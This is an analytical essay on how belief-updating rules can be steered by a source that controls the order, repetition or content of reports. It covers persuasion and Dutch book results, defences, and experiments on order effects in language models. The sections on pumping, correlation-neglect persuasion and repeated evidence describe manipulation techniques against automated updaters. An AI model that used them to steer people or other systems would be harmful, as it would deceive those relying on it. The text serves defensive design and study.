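Much of this may seem irrelevant to someone who builds AI systems. Even if the camera is unreliable and the cable noisy, the system can be certain of the message it received, such as a classifier's logged output, and condition on that. The hardware that does the reasoning can also fail, but engineers usually handle that at a lower level, for example by running the same computation on separate machines and comparing the results.

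Schwarz reaches a similar position by asking how to build a robot that looks for mushrooms. If each camera signal always set the same new probabilities, the robot would lose the effect of earlier evidence, so it should instead store how probable each signal is in each situation. It should also be able to revise these stored probabilities as it learns about its surroundings, so they belong with its other beliefs, and the robot is then conditioning on the signal.

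Schwarz argues that this doesn't require a mushroom-hunting robot to have opinions about electrical events in its own camera. The designer can instead add extra propositions to the robot's beliefs, which may be bare tags such as "A", "B" and "C", and arrange for each signal to make one tag certain. The tags need not describe the signals. If someone later fits a camera with different electronics, the designer changes which signal goes with which tag and may be able to leave the robot's beliefs alone. Schwarz suggests that human perception could work in the same way, with what he calls an imaginary dimension of possibility.

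The proposal removes one of Jeffrey's reasons for giving up certainty, since an agent can become certain of a tag without being able to put its experience into words. The agent still needs probabilities that connect the tags to the world. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible values, so nobody can list the probability of each one in each situation. The designer needs a compact model of everything between the world and the bits, including the light, the lens, the software that compresses the picture and anyone who might have interfered with it.

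Conditioning works best when the truth is among the hypotheses an AI considers, but an AI smaller than the world can't consider every way the world might be. For example, if two programs play rock-paper-scissors, each trying to predict and beat the other, they can't both contain a perfect model of their opponent. Radical probabilism doesn't supply the missing hypotheses, but its standards of convergence and calibration still make sense when the truth lies outside the ones the AI considers.

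The designer has the better argument about cameras and messages. Every system translates its input into evidence somewhere, and one that accepts likelihood ratios directly has only moved that step into the device that produces them. The designer's case is weaker for the results of the system's own thinking. When a heuristic suggests that a number is prime, or a quick check suggests that a plan is safe, the result doesn't come in through a sensor, and no one has a list of likelihoods for it.

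Training gives a more practical reason to accept soft evidence. Suppose a teacher wants to correct how a system thinks about an abstract question, such as whether a certain kind of argument is sound. In the strict version, the system observes that the teacher pressed a button and has to use a model of the teacher to infer what this implies about the argument. In the direct version, the teacher enters virtual evidence on the abstract proposition. If the system gave "this argument is sound" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher enters 3:1 in favour, the odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1 and the probability rises to 0.67.

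The direct version lets a teacher give feedback on matters that no sensor could report, before the system has a useful model of teachers. It also requires the system to accept the teacher's 3 to 1 on trust. If the teacher was tired, or someone else had taken over the keyboard, a system that stored only the new probability can't isolate the effect of that feedback and undo it. Designers who use this kind of feedback should therefore record each entry and who made it, so that the system can condition on the record once it has a model of its teachers.

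## What a source that controls the sequence can do to each rule

If a system applies a fixed rule to each report as it arrives, a source that controls the sequence of reports can steer it, even if every report is individually accurate. How far the source can steer the system depends on the rule and on what the source can change. Results without a named author are derived here from the rules' formulas.

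### Three degrees of control

A source with the first degree of control has a fixed set of reports, must send each one once, and chooses only the order. Someone who can rearrange a message queue has this much control. At the second degree, the source can also resend any report as often as it likes, and the system doesn't detect the copies. At the third degree, the source also chooses the numbers in the reports. At every degree, the system applies its rule to each message without accounting for why the source sent it.

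### Jeffrey conditioning: the last word

The latest report on a partition replaces all the earlier ones, so a source that controls only the order can choose which report sets the final probabilities. If ten cameras have sent ten different probabilities for "red", the source can put the one it prefers last. When reports concern different but dependent partitions, the order can also change beliefs that the last report doesn't mention, as in the Ashby example, where the probability of rain ended at 0.10 or 0.45 depending on the order.

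Reports of certainty are an exception, because Jeffrey's rule can't lower a probability of 1. If a source sends a 1 early, later reports from everyone else have no effect. A system can prevent this by rejecting reports of exactly 0 or 1.

Sending a copy of a report right after the original changes nothing, but repetition matters when different reports alternate, as in iterative proportional fitting. When the two village reports alternated, the effect of their early order disappeared after a few rounds.

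*Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (Brossard and Leuridan, 2016) fully describes such alternation for two partitions. If any distributions satisfy both reports and give no weight to anything the receiver has ruled out, the beliefs converge to the one closest to the receiver's initial beliefs. If none do, the beliefs settle into a cycle between two distributions, one after each kind of report, and these are the same whichever report came first.

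Reports on the same partition clash whenever their numbers differ, so alternating "red, 0.8" and "red, 0.6" moves the belief back and forth. Reports on different partitions can clash only if the receiver has ruled out some combination of cells. Suppose rain reaches Ashby only by crossing Barton, so a flood-warning system gives "rain in Ashby only" probability zero. Its starting probabilities are 0.45 for rain in both villages, 0.10 for Barton only and 0.45 for neither. One report puts rain in Ashby at 0.6, and another puts rain in Barton at 0.3. These probabilities can't both hold, because rain in Ashby implies rain in Barton.

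If the source alternates these reports for long enough, the system gives rain in both villages a probability of 0.6 after every Ashby report and 0.3 after every Barton report, and gives the rest to rain in neither. The source can choose which of these two sets of probabilities the system ends with by choosing when to stop. The probability of "Barton only" falls towards zero, because each later round multiplies it by about 0.29, although neither report singles out that case.

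The effect of the early order can take a long time to fade. *Limit points of the iterative scaling procedure* (Aas, 2012) gives a numerical example in which a cell that converges to zero still holds about 8% of its row's total after 1,000 steps. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds such cells without running the procedure to the end.

At the third degree, the source can set the partition's probabilities to any values with one message. It still benefits from controlling the sequence, because another source's next report on the same partition would replace those values.

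### Likelihood ratios: repetition and hidden dependence

Under likelihood-ratio updating, a source can't change the assistant's final odds by reordering the evidence, but it can push them almost as far as it likes by repeating evidence if the assistant doesn't recognise the repetition. Suppose the assistant's odds on "red" start at 1 to 4, and the source has one honest report with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of red.

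| Times the system counts the report | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "red" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "ripe" | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

If the source also has an honest report against "red", it can repeat that report instead and drive the probability towards zero. Garber's objection was about an agent that mistakenly counts the same glimpse many times, but a source can cause this mistake on purpose.

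The messages don't have to be copies of each other. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) studies a receiver who knows how reliable each signal is by itself but wrongly treats the signals as independent. The sender chooses how reliable each signal is and how the signals are correlated. With enough signals, the sender can bring the receiver close to any belief it chooses with probability approaching 1, and it can choose a different belief depending on what is true.

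In the main example, a claim is equally likely to be true or false. The sender wants the receiver to give it a probability of at most 1/3 when it is true and at least 2/3 when it is false. With a single signal, the sender can succeed a third of the time. Sending a slightly weaker signal twice raises this to 41%. Exact copies can never raise it above 50%, because a signal that favours the claim must be more common when the claim is true.

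Signals that partly disagree work better. Suppose the sender uses three signals, each right two times in three. When the claim is true, all three favour it half the time, and in the other half, one favours it and two oppose it. Each signal is then right with probability

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

which is the reliability the receiver expects. When the claim is false, the sender does the reverse. The receiver counts a split of two against one as net evidence of 2 to 1 for the majority, so the sender succeeds half the time. With ten signals, each right only 60% of the time, the sender succeeds two times in three.

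A receiver who knew how the sender had combined the three signals would never be wrong, because when all three agree they are always right, and when only two agree those two are always wrong. Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, in which the receiver suspects no correlation and the sender may have many signals. But each signal would pass an accuracy test on its own, so a designer can't rule out this kind of manipulation by testing sources one at a time.

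A source with the third degree of control doesn't need these techniques. If it is allowed to state its own ratio, it can claim "a million to 1" in a single message.

### Maximum entropy: the pump

For reports about a single partition, maximum-entropy updating agrees with Jeffrey conditioning, so a source has the same power over both. Under maximum-entropy updating, a source can also report a conditional probability and thereby change the probability of the condition. In the Judy Benjamin case, Judy is told that if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in the Headquarters area is 3/4. This report lowers her probability of being in Red territory from 0.5 to 0.467. A source can repeat the effect by reporting 3/4, then 1/2, then 3/4 again.

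To derive the result, let p be Judy's current probability for the Headquarters area given Red, and let q be the figure in the next report. The update multiplies her odds on Red by e^(−K), where

K(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

A second report that restores p multiplies the odds by e^(−K(p, q)). Adding the two exponents gives

K(q, p) + K(p, q) = (q − p) × {ln[q / (1 − q)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]}

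This is positive whenever p and q differ. When p and q are 1/2 and 3/4, it is 1/4 × ln 3, so each cycle multiplies the odds on Red by 3^(−1/4), or about 0.76.

| Complete cycles of "3/4" and "1/2" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Red | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

At the end of every cycle, the quantity in the reports is back at 1/2. Judy's probabilities for the two Red areas, given that she is in Red, are the same as before the radio came on. Only her probability of being in Red, which no message mentioned, has changed.

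Csiszár proved in 1975, in a theorem that Brossard and Leuridan restate, that cycling through a finite number of linear constraints converges to the closest distribution that satisfies all of them, if there is one that gives no weight to anything ruled out at the start. In the pump, the report of 3/4 requires the Red Headquarters area to be three times as probable as the Red Second Company area, and the report of 1/2 requires the two to be equally probable. Both requirements hold only if both areas have probability zero, so cycling through the reports moves Judy towards certainty that she is in Blue territory.

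This would be reasonable if both reports still applied, because two incompatible claims about what is true in Red would be a reason to reject Red. It is a mistake if the second report replaces the first.

Larger swings between reports lower the probability of Red faster. The three reports 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 take it from 0.5 to 0.02. A source that wants to raise the probability of Red can instead report on the two Blue areas, which lowers the probability of Blue in the same way.

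An honest source can also run the pump by accident. If its estimate fluctuates between 0.45 and 0.55, each full cycle multiplies the odds on the condition by about 0.96, so a hundred cycles reduce its probability from 0.5 to about 0.02. Changing the proportions within Red while holding its total probability fixed, as recommended earlier, prevents both deliberate and accidental pumping.

### A limit that all three rules share

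Under these rules, a source can't move every belief as far as it likes. Suppose it may report only on certain partitions. A joint cell is the intersection of one cell from each partition, such as "red and fragrant". The source's reports can't change any probability conditional on a joint cell.

The proof is short. A Jeffrey update multiplies the probability of every possibility in a joint cell by the same number, and so does a likelihood-ratio update. A maximum-entropy update does too, if the constraint concerns only the probabilities of the joint cells, because changing the proportions inside a cell would add relative entropy without helping to satisfy the constraint. For any target proposition A, then, after any number of updates,

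new(A) = the sum over all joint cells c of old(A | c) × new(c)

This is a weighted average of the old conditional probabilities, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. Repetition, order and the choice of numbers affect only the weights.

For the crate of tomatoes, the joint cells of colour and scent are:

| Joint cell | Tomatoes | Ripe | Probability of "ripe" in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
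| Red and fragrant | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Red, not fragrant | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Fragrant, not red | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 60 | 4 | 0.07 |

A source that may report only on colour can move the probability of "ripe" anywhere between 0.125 and 0.75. If it may also report on scent, the range widens to 0.07 to 0.90. A designer could therefore require a probability of 0.95 before the assistant ships a tomato as ripe, so that no sequence of messages about colour and scent could trigger a shipment by itself.

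The limit no longer holds if the source may report on ripeness directly or add its own partitions. It also gives no protection if the source supplied the conditional probabilities, and it doesn't apply to a system that treats the act of reporting as evidence. If a grower praises a tomato's colour only when the tomato is unripe, the praise is evidence about ripeness within each joint cell. A system that takes this into account can rightly end outside the range.

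### Conditioning on the source's choice

A more careful updater conditions on the fact that this source, with its own aims and opportunities, chose to send this message now, but a source can still persuade it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation, the judge knows the design, and the prosecutor must report the result honestly.

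A fully revealing investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and points to guilt three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. The chance of an incriminating result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the probability of guilt given that result is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time, although she knows 70% of defendants are innocent and the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

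Her average belief is still 0.3, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This is the martingale condition. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it is the only restriction, so for any spread of later beliefs that averages to the prior, there is an investigation that produces it. The condition also implies that the prosecutor can't do better than 60%. If the judge reached 0.5 more often than that, her average belief would be above 0.3. In general, the chance that a source can raise such an updater's probability from p to a threshold t is at most p / t.

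Splitting the investigation into stages doesn't help against this judge, even if the prosecutor decides after each result whether to continue. A single investigation can produce the same spread of final beliefs as any such sequence (Azrieli and Das, 2025, *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*).

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't conceal results. Suppose instead that the prosecutor can run the test five times in secret and show one incriminating result if there is any. An innocent defendant produces at least one with probability 1 − (4/7)^5, or about 0.94. A judge who takes the result at face value still raises the probability of guilt to 0.5, and so convicts about 96% of defendants. A judge who sees the same result but accounts for how the prosecutor selected it raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.31 and never convicts.

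The guarantee about averages also depends on whose probabilities one uses. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, when two people start with different opinions, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's opinion closer to their own starting point. Suppose a source gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and the receiver gives it 0.3. The receiver expects a test that is right 80% of the time to leave their belief at 0.3 on average, but the source expects it to raise that belief to about 0.40 on average. If the source's opinion is accurate, the source can expect to move the receiver in its direction without deception. Alonso and Câmara study how a sender can use such a difference in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*.

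### Receivers that depart from Bayes' theorem

An updater that makes mistakes isn't always easier to steer. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) point out that a sender does worst with a stubborn receiver who never updates and best with a gullible one who adopts any suggested belief. They consider a large class of rules in which the receiver's new belief is a fixed distortion of the correct one. If the distortions are invertible, no rule in the class is better or worse for the sender in every situation.

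*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) gives the judge in the prosecutor example a simple bias. If she moves her belief only half as far as the evidence warrants, the best single investigation must raise the correct probability of guilt to 0.7 to get a conviction, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to 43%. If she moves it one and a half times as far as she should, the rate rises from 60% to 69%. Having to release part of the evidence first hurts the prosecutor when the judge underreacts and helps when she overreacts.

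Azrieli and Das find that sequences often help the sender against cautious receivers too. This is compatible with Kobayashi's result because his example fixes how the first stage divides the evidence, while their model lets the sender choose every stage and stop at any time. For example, if the best single investigation proves the cautious judge's defendant innocent, she moves only halfway to zero and still gives guilt a probability of 0.15. The prosecutor can then order a second test that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates about 3% of the innocent. An incriminating result brings her probability of guilt up to 0.5, so the overall conviction rate rises from 42.9% to 44.6%.

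The order of results also affects such a receiver. Suppose she starts at 0.5, moves halfway to the Bayesian posterior each time, and sees two conflicting results that are each right 75% of the time. She ends at 0.509 if the favourable result comes last and at 0.491 if it comes first. The effect is small, and Azrieli and Das note that even an arbitrarily long sequence gives the sender only limited power over this receiver, unlike one who neglects correlation.

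In a paper revised in April 2026, Kobayashi proves that, under mild conditions, a sender can never gain from sequencing evidence if and only if the receiver's rule is divisible. A rule is divisible if updating on two pieces of evidence in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once. This supports designing systems whose updates don't depend on order, but the theorem assumes that the receiver knows what each stage of the investigation can show. The receiver in Levy and colleagues' model uses a divisible rule, multiplying likelihood ratios, but can still be fully manipulated because it has the wrong model of how the signals are related.

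### What a bookmaker needs to know

Order-dependence alone doesn't expose an agent to a Dutch book. Suppose the flood-warning system knows that it will receive both original village reports but not which will come first. Its probability for rain in Ashby will end at 0.10 or 0.45, depending on the order. If the system considers the two orders equally likely, the martingale condition requires its current probability to be 0.275, so it would price a $100 ticket on rain in Ashby at $27.50. A bookmaker who knows no more than the system can't be sure whether to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

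A bookmaker who chooses the order after the trade can profit whether they sold or bought the ticket. If they sold it to the system, they put the Ashby report last and buy the ticket back for $10. If they bought it, they put the Barton report last and sell the ticket back for $45. The profit is $17.50 in both cases. No other starting price would make the system safer, because it would increase the profit in one of them.

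The bookmaker can profit indefinitely by repeating its trades. Suppose a Jeffrey updater gives "red" a probability of 0.6. The bookmaker buys a $100 ticket on "red" from it for $60, has the source send "0.8", sells the ticket back for $80, and has the source send "0.6". Each round earns $20. Using likelihood ratios doesn't prevent this if the assistant counts every repeated report as new evidence. Alternating reports of 4 to 1 for and against "red" can move its probability between 0.2 and 0.5, which earns the bookmaker $30 a round.

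The bookmaker has to know the next message in advance, but doesn't need to know anything about tomatoes. Anyone who already knows a test result can profit from an agent that doesn't, so losing to someone with inside information isn't irrational in itself. The agent's fault is that it keeps losing on the same two messages. An agent that modelled the source would soon stop responding to them.

Exploiting maximum-entropy updating requires the least knowledge, because the bookmaker needs to know only that Judy will hear a figure for the two Red areas. The bookmaker sells her a $100 ticket on Red for $50 beforehand and buys it back afterwards. If the figure is 3/4, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for $46.70 and makes $3.30. The bookmaker breaks even if the figure is 1/2 and doesn't lose money at any figure.

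### Defences and their gaps

Requiring likelihood ratios instead of new probabilities stops the source from overriding earlier evidence by reporting last. The source can still repeat or exaggerate evidence, and the receiver loses a useful warning sign. Munk and colleagues showed that new probabilities can contradict the receiver's model but a likelihood ratio never does, so the receiver can't reject any single ratio as impossible.

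A ratio is also an interpretation of the evidence, and the source may have reasons to slant it. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) studies a persuader who gives a listener a model for interpreting news before it arrives. The listener accepts any model that correctly predicts how often each kind of news will arrive. Suppose a hazard is present half the time, and a detector beeps half the time whether or not the hazard is present. The persuader can claim that the detector beeps in 90% of hazardous cases and 10% of safe ones. This also predicts beeps half the time, so the false ratio of 9 to 1 passes the listener's check.

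A designer who later learns the truth of each case can run a better test, by averaging the ratios in favour of a proposition over the cases where it turned out false. If the ratios are honest, this average can't exceed 1 in the long run. For example, if a classifier is right 80% of the time on both red tomatoes and others, the honest ratio for "red" is 4 when it labels a tomato red and 1/4 when it doesn't. Over the tomatoes that aren't red, these average 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. If the operator exaggerates them to 16 and 1/16, the average is 3.25. The test doesn't help with one-off claims or with questions that nobody settles.

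Tracking provenance means recording where each message came from and which earlier messages it drew on. It stops exact copies, and it lets the system withdraw everything that came from a source it no longer trusts. But it doesn't detect coordination that leaves no trace. The ten signals in Levy and colleagues' example could come from ten different accounts, each with a different text and an accurate record. To detect the coordination, the system would have to compare how often the accounts agree with how often independent sources would agree, given the truth.

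Fitting all current reports jointly removes the effect of order and reveals clashes before they cause oscillation. Brossard and Leuridan give an exact test for two partitions. Two reports clash if the receiver thinks a group of cells in one partition can't occur together with a group in the other, but the reported probabilities of the two groups add up to more than 1. For example, reports of 0.6 for rain in Ashby and 0.7 for a dry Barton clash because the receiver thinks they can't both happen and the probabilities add up to 1.3.

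Joint fitting makes the Judy Benjamin pump worse if the system keeps outdated reports on its list. The reports of 3/4 and 1/2 can both hold only if Red has probability zero, so Judy would reach in one step the value that the pump only approaches. The system has to know which reports replace earlier ones, and if it relies on the source for this, the source can choose which of its claims remain in force. Joint fitting also doesn't protect against false numbers.

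Modelling the source offers the most protection, because it can account for selection, repetition and timing together. A source can still persuade the system up to the limit of p / t, and the protection depends on the model's accuracy. A system that underestimates how many tests a source ran in secret will give too much weight to the one it sees. A source may also mislead the system about when the world changed. Budkuley and Choudhari study this problem with a selfish sender who designs the signals that a receiver uses to detect the change. If the source is unfamiliar, the system may have no basis for a model and must then decide how suspicious to be at the start.

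The easiest defence is to re-run the updates in shuffled order, which requires no knowledge of the source. If the answers differ, order has influenced the system's belief. Averaging over all orders removes that influence, but the average may not be a good answer. For rain in Ashby, the average is 0.275, but the right figure was 0.10 if a single forecaster held both views, and 0.34 if two observers had reported separate evidence. Shuffling also discards order that matters, such as when a correction must follow the claim it corrects.

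Shuffling reports can even create a new way to manipulate the system. If an ordinary Jeffrey updater receives nine copies of "red, 0.8" and then a single "red, 0.6", it ends at 0.6. After shuffling, one of the copies comes last nine times in ten, so the average final probability is 0.78. The source can no longer control the order, but it now has an incentive to send copies, so a system that shuffles its reports has to remove duplicates first.

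## Whether language models' beliefs depend on the order of evidence

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It has no built-in rule for updating beliefs, so only experiments can show whether the order of evidence affects what it believes. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that it does. Their results differ on whether early or late evidence counts for more, and order has almost no effect on some models.

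### Reading a belief from a model

Researchers commonly measure a model's belief in three ways. They can ask the model to state a probability in its reply, look up the probability it assigns to a particular next token, such as "yes", or have it choose an answer over many runs and count the choices. After reading a description of a tomato, a model might write that the tomato is 70% likely to be ripe, assign the token "yes" a probability of 0.95, and answer "yes" in all 100 runs.

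These readings can disagree because they measure different things. A probability that the model states is generated text, and may imitate how people express confidence. A token probability also reflects the model's preference for some wordings over others. A choice shows only which answer the model favors, so it would not change if reordering the evidence lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6.

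*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares beliefs read from inside a model with the beliefs it states during a game. It finds that the internal beliefs follow Bayes' theorem much more closely in early rounds, and that updating gets worse as the game goes on. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models logic puzzles along with wrong solutions. When Qwen3-32B could write out its working, it rejected every wrong solution it was asked to judge, but it adopted all of them when it had to solve the same puzzles.

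The beliefs a model reports also depend on how it is asked. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, had models predict several points on a curve, in separate queries or all in one reply. The single reply gave smoother curves that fitted the observed data less well, because each prediction also depended on the ones before it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that models give substantially different probabilities depending on whether they estimate the likelihoods before or after the prior and the posterior. An experiment on the order of evidence therefore has to ask the same questions in the same way each time.

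A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who has seen one head and one tail should give heads on the next toss the same probability as someone who has seen a hundred of each, but should revise it much faster as more tosses come in. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests for this difference by giving the model 8, 16 or 32 more coin tosses, in several orders, and then asking for its prediction again.

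### Six criminal cases

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of order most directly. The study used six real Polish criminal cases, each simplified to a statement of the charges, an incriminating part and an exonerating part. A model read the charges, then the two parts in one order or the other. It then rated the probability that the defendant was guilty on a scale from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half the conditions, it also gave a rating after the first part.

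Bessis and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from May 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025. They ran 720 independent trials for each model under each of four sets of instructions. They compared the results with an earlier experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, in which 120 people gave 715 final ratings of the same cases. Some were judges, prosecutors or defence attorneys, and others had no legal background.

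The table gives the mean final ratings under the basic instructions.

| | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, final rating only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with intermediate rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, final rating only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with intermediate rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, final rating only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
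| People, with intermediate rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Both models and the human participants gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. Small differences between these means are unreliable, because the cases differed greatly in how guilty the defendant seemed and random assignment left a slightly different mix of cases in each cell. In a regression that adjusts for the case, the order effect is still clear in both models.

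In people, the intermediate rating pushed the final rating further towards whichever part came last. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders, and in GPT-5.2 it did so only when the incriminating part came last. In all three groups, the gap between the two orders was wider with an intermediate rating than without one. A system that asks a model for a running estimate after each document may therefore make the model's final estimate depend more on the order of the documents. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on its own earlier answer, but they did not test whether a neutral question at the same point would have the same effect.

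Instructions did little to reduce the order effect. One version told the model to answer as a legal expert, another to reason carefully, and a third to be ready to justify its judgment. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, and the other two made no reliable difference. In GPT-5.2, the instruction to be ready to justify its judgment increased the effect by 0.39 points, and the others made no reliable difference. An order effect remained under every set of instructions. It wasn't due to random variation in the output, since lowering the models' randomness setting left the pattern of ratings almost unchanged.

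The experiment did not include prompts that make the model write out its reasoning step by step. It also can't separate the effect of order from the effect of distance from the question, because a part that comes last is also nearer to the question. Bessis and colleagues mention another possible cause: later statements in ordinary writing often correct or sum up earlier ones. If the models have learned this, they may be treating order as evidence of what the writer concluded. That could be reasonable for an ordinary article, but the experimenters assigned the order here at random.

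### A law in which earlier beliefs fade

Kawada and Kellis fitted a formula to this kind of behaviour. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, in eight domains from arithmetic to genetics. In a typical trial, the model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator or a user reports 137. Kawada and Kellis measured the probability the model gave to each answer, first without the report and then with it in the prompt.

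In their law, a message changes the odds between the answer it proposes and any other answer as follows:

new odds = (old odds)^w × t

Here t is the strength of the message and w is the weight given to the earlier belief. Bayes' theorem is the case where w = 1 and t is the likelihood ratio. A model that trusts calculators should have a large t for calculator reports, but its w should still be 1, because trusting a source is no reason to discount earlier evidence.

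Suppose a model starts with odds of 9:1 in favour of 127 over 137, and the report favours 137 by 30:1. A Bayesian ends at 30:9, or about 3.3:1, in favour of 137. A model with w = 0.5 first shrinks its starting odds from 9:1 to 3:1, so it ends at 10:1 in favour of 137.

Kawada and Kellis estimated w by showing each model different wrong answers to the same problem and measuring how much an answer's initial support carried over into its final support. w ranged from 0.20 in Qwen3-4B to 0.64 in Llama-3.3-70B among the nine models that took the full arithmetic test, and from 0.13 to 0.69 across 51 other combinations of model and domain. In every model tested on arithmetic, w was lower when the report came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came in a user's sentence (0.30 to 0.85).

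A weight below 1 makes order matter as soon as there are two messages. The second message acts on the odds that the first one left:

odds after two messages = (old odds)^(w²) × t1^w × t2

After n messages, the first has an exponent of w^(n−1) and the latest has an exponent of 1. With w = 0.5, evidence that arrived five messages ago has an exponent of 1/32, so a factor of 1,000 counts as only 1.24. Swapping two messages changes the final odds by a factor of

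(t1^w × t2) / (t2^w × t1) = (t2 / t1)^(1−w)

This is greater than 1 whenever the second message favours the answer more than the first does, so an answer always gains when the more favourable message comes last.

The weight w places a model on a scale between two rules described earlier. With w = 1, the formula is likelihood-ratio updating, in which order makes no difference. With w = 0, the latest message replaces everything before it, as in Jeffrey conditioning on a single partition. Suppose someone starts at even odds and receives one message of 4 to 1 for a claim and one of 4 to 1 against it.

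| Weight of earlier belief | Final probability: "for" first, "against" last | Final probability: "against" first, "for" last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (likelihood ratios) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 (Jeffrey's rule, with reports of 0.8 and 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The comparison with Jeffrey's rule holds only for the question the messages are about. Jeffrey's rule leaves all probabilities conditional on the partition unchanged, so it can preserve much of the older evidence about other matters. The law describes competing answers to one question and has nothing that corresponds to these conditional probabilities.

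A fading memory also limits how far agreeing messages can raise the odds of a claim. With w = 0.5, a long series of separate messages that each favour the claim by 4 to 1 can raise the odds to at most 16 to 1, whereas a Bayesian who treated the messages as independent would soon be nearly certain.

### Testing the law on two messages

The formula for two messages is a prediction based on experiments with one message, so Kawada and Kellis tested it separately. They gave nine models two messages in both orders, using 300 arithmetic problems per model. As assumed in the law, the effect of the second message depended strongly on the odds after the first message and hardly at all on the odds before either message. When the two messages agreed, the second had less effect than the first.

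Later messages counted for more in all nine models, as the law predicts, but the order effect was smaller than predicted. The order effect is measured as the change in the final log odds when two messages swap places, per unit of difference between the messages' separate effects. The law predicts a value of 1 − w.

| Model | Predicted order effect | Measured order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.47 | 0.44 |
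| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.91 | 0.08 |

The law therefore predicts the order effect well in the Llama models but predicts its size poorly in the others. The law predicted the largest order effect for Qwen3-32B, which tied for the smallest. Even a small order effect can matter, because single messages moved the odds a lot. In Llama-3.3-70B, a tool report typically moved the log odds by about 24 and a user's sentence by about 14. With a measured effect of 0.44, swapping two such messages would change the final odds by a factor of roughly 80.

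Two other papers describe the same kind of fading. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, gave language models sequences such as dice rolls and found that a Bayesian filter with exponential forgetting described the models' updates better than one without. The rate of forgetting varied widely between models. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) uses an update of the same form, which raises the earlier belief to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the likelihood of the new evidence.

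Forgetting is sometimes correct. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the true probabilities shifted over time, and an observer of a changing die should give less weight to old rolls. This doesn't justify the behavior Kawada and Kellis found, because the value of 4 × 28 + 15 doesn't change.

### Evidence spread over a conversation

Most users give a model evidence over several turns, and the model replies in between. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied this setting with seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters. They measured a model's beliefs by the probabilities it gave to answer letters such as "A" and "B". Models often prefer one letter regardless of the answer it stands for, so the researchers rotated the answers through all the positions and averaged the results.

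In the simplest task, a model sees 100 tosses of a coin of unknown bias, one per turn, and predicts the next toss each time. If every bias is equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule gives the correct probability of heads. After 15 heads in 20 tosses, for example, it is about 0.73. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

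Samanta and colleagues also gave the models the same tosses in a single prompt. The smaller models could produce noticeably different beliefs in the two formats, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The tosses and their order were identical, so the format alone caused the difference. A test that puts all the evidence in one prompt may therefore poorly predict how a small model behaves in conversation.

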